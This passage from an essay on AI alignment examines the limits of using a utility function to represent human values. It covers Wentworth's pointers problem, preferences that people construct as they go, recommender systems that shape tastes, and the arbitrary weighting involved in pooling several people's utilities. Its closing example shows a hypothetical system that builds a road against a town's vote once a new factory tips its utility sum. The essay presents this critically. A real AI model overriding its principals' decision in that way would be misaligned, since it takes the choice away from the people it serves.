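The sum runs over the outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of each given action a. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions acts as if they had such a function. They must be able to compare any two gambles, avoid circular preferences, respond smoothly to changes in probability, and keep their ranking of two gambles when each is mixed with the same third one. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale.

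On Wentworth's view, an important strength of this formula is that U applies to outcomes and not to anyone's impression of them, so it can express the wish that a lost friend is really happy. It also requires trade-offs, which lists of virtues do not. But its inputs have to be the latent variables in people's own models, so a programmer who writes U in terms of camera images or survey answers has defined something other than human values.

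Wentworth doesn't think that human values are a utility function, and suspects that people simply can't compare some outcomes. Take someone who has no preference between becoming a violinist and becoming a lawyer. If the two careers had equal utility, an extra £100 for the lawyer would settle the matter, and it usually doesn't. Two functions describe this person better than one:

| | Violinist | Lawyer | Lawyer with £100 more |
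|---|---|---|---|
| Score for meaning | 10 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Score for security | 7 | 9 | 9.1 |

If the person prefers one option to another only when both scores agree, the £100 doesn't affect the choice between violinist and lawyer, but it does make the better-paid legal job preferable to the other legal job. Wentworth points out that this change doesn't solve the pointers problem, because both scores still depend on latent variables.

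In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell suggest when it makes sense to say that someone has values. They think the brain treats its reward signals, such as pleasure and unease, as evidence about what it values. In their view, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent valuation summarises those signals, much as a single character summarises what the Harry Potter books and films show. If a drug suddenly changes the signals, the best summary is that something has interfered with them, whereas a change that lasts for years after the birth of a child is better summarised as a change in the person's values. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this is an empirical claim, and that sceptics would be right if no such summary worked.

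Commenters found the line between interference and real change less clear. Some drug users say they value the drug. A child whose friends admire hard work may come to find duty rewarding. With parents who loved puzzles, the same child might have found discovery rewarding instead. A summary of the child's signals would describe either outcome well but wouldn't show whether the upbringing revealed the child's values or produced them.

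Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from decades of psychology that people construct many preferences as they go. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when doctors give its survival rate than when they give its death rate. The outcomes are identical, so the utility function U has to give both descriptions the same number. Someone who believes in stable underlying values can call the difference in people's answers a mistake, but Kanwal and Tran would say that the question helped create the preference. They also think abstract values, such as security and benevolence, are more stable than everyday wants and are organised similarly across cultures, so a utility function may distort some layers of preference more than others.

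A fixed U is particularly misleading for systems that influence what people want. Suppose a listener now gets 6 units of enjoyment from jazz and 4 from pop, and a month of pop would change this to 3 and 8. A music service should play jazz if it goes by the listener's present tastes, but pop if it goes by the tastes it could create. The formula provides no way to choose which U to use. Kanwal and Tran want designers to control how systems change people, for example by ruling out manipulation and favouring changes that people endorse on reflection. These limits are sensible, but they are also value judgements, and people will disagree about what counts as manipulation.

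Combining several people's values requires another choice. Suppose a town can afford only one project:

| | Park | Clinic | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Total if Ben's utilities are tripled | 10 | 24 | 30 |

The clinic has the higher total in the first comparison, and the road does in the second. Yet tripling Ben's numbers doesn't change his preferences, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Studying Ann's and Ben's separate choices therefore can't show which total is correct. Somebody has to decide how much weight each person gets, and communities make such decisions through elections, budgets and argument.

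Leibo and colleagues think those procedures are most of what matters, but a utility function over projects leaves them out. A mathematician could include them by redefining the outcomes, so that "a road after a fair vote" differs from "a road that the mayor imposed". But if outcomes can include every detail of how people reached them, any behaviour will fit some utility function, as the stuck switch did.

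The repair also makes a vote something that other values can outweigh. Suppose the town votes for the clinic, and the system values respect for the vote at 5 units. Including those 5 units, the clinic is worth 17 and the road 10, so the system builds the clinic. If a new factory then raises the road's value to 18, the system builds the road. Most voters would say that the factory was a reason to hold another vote.
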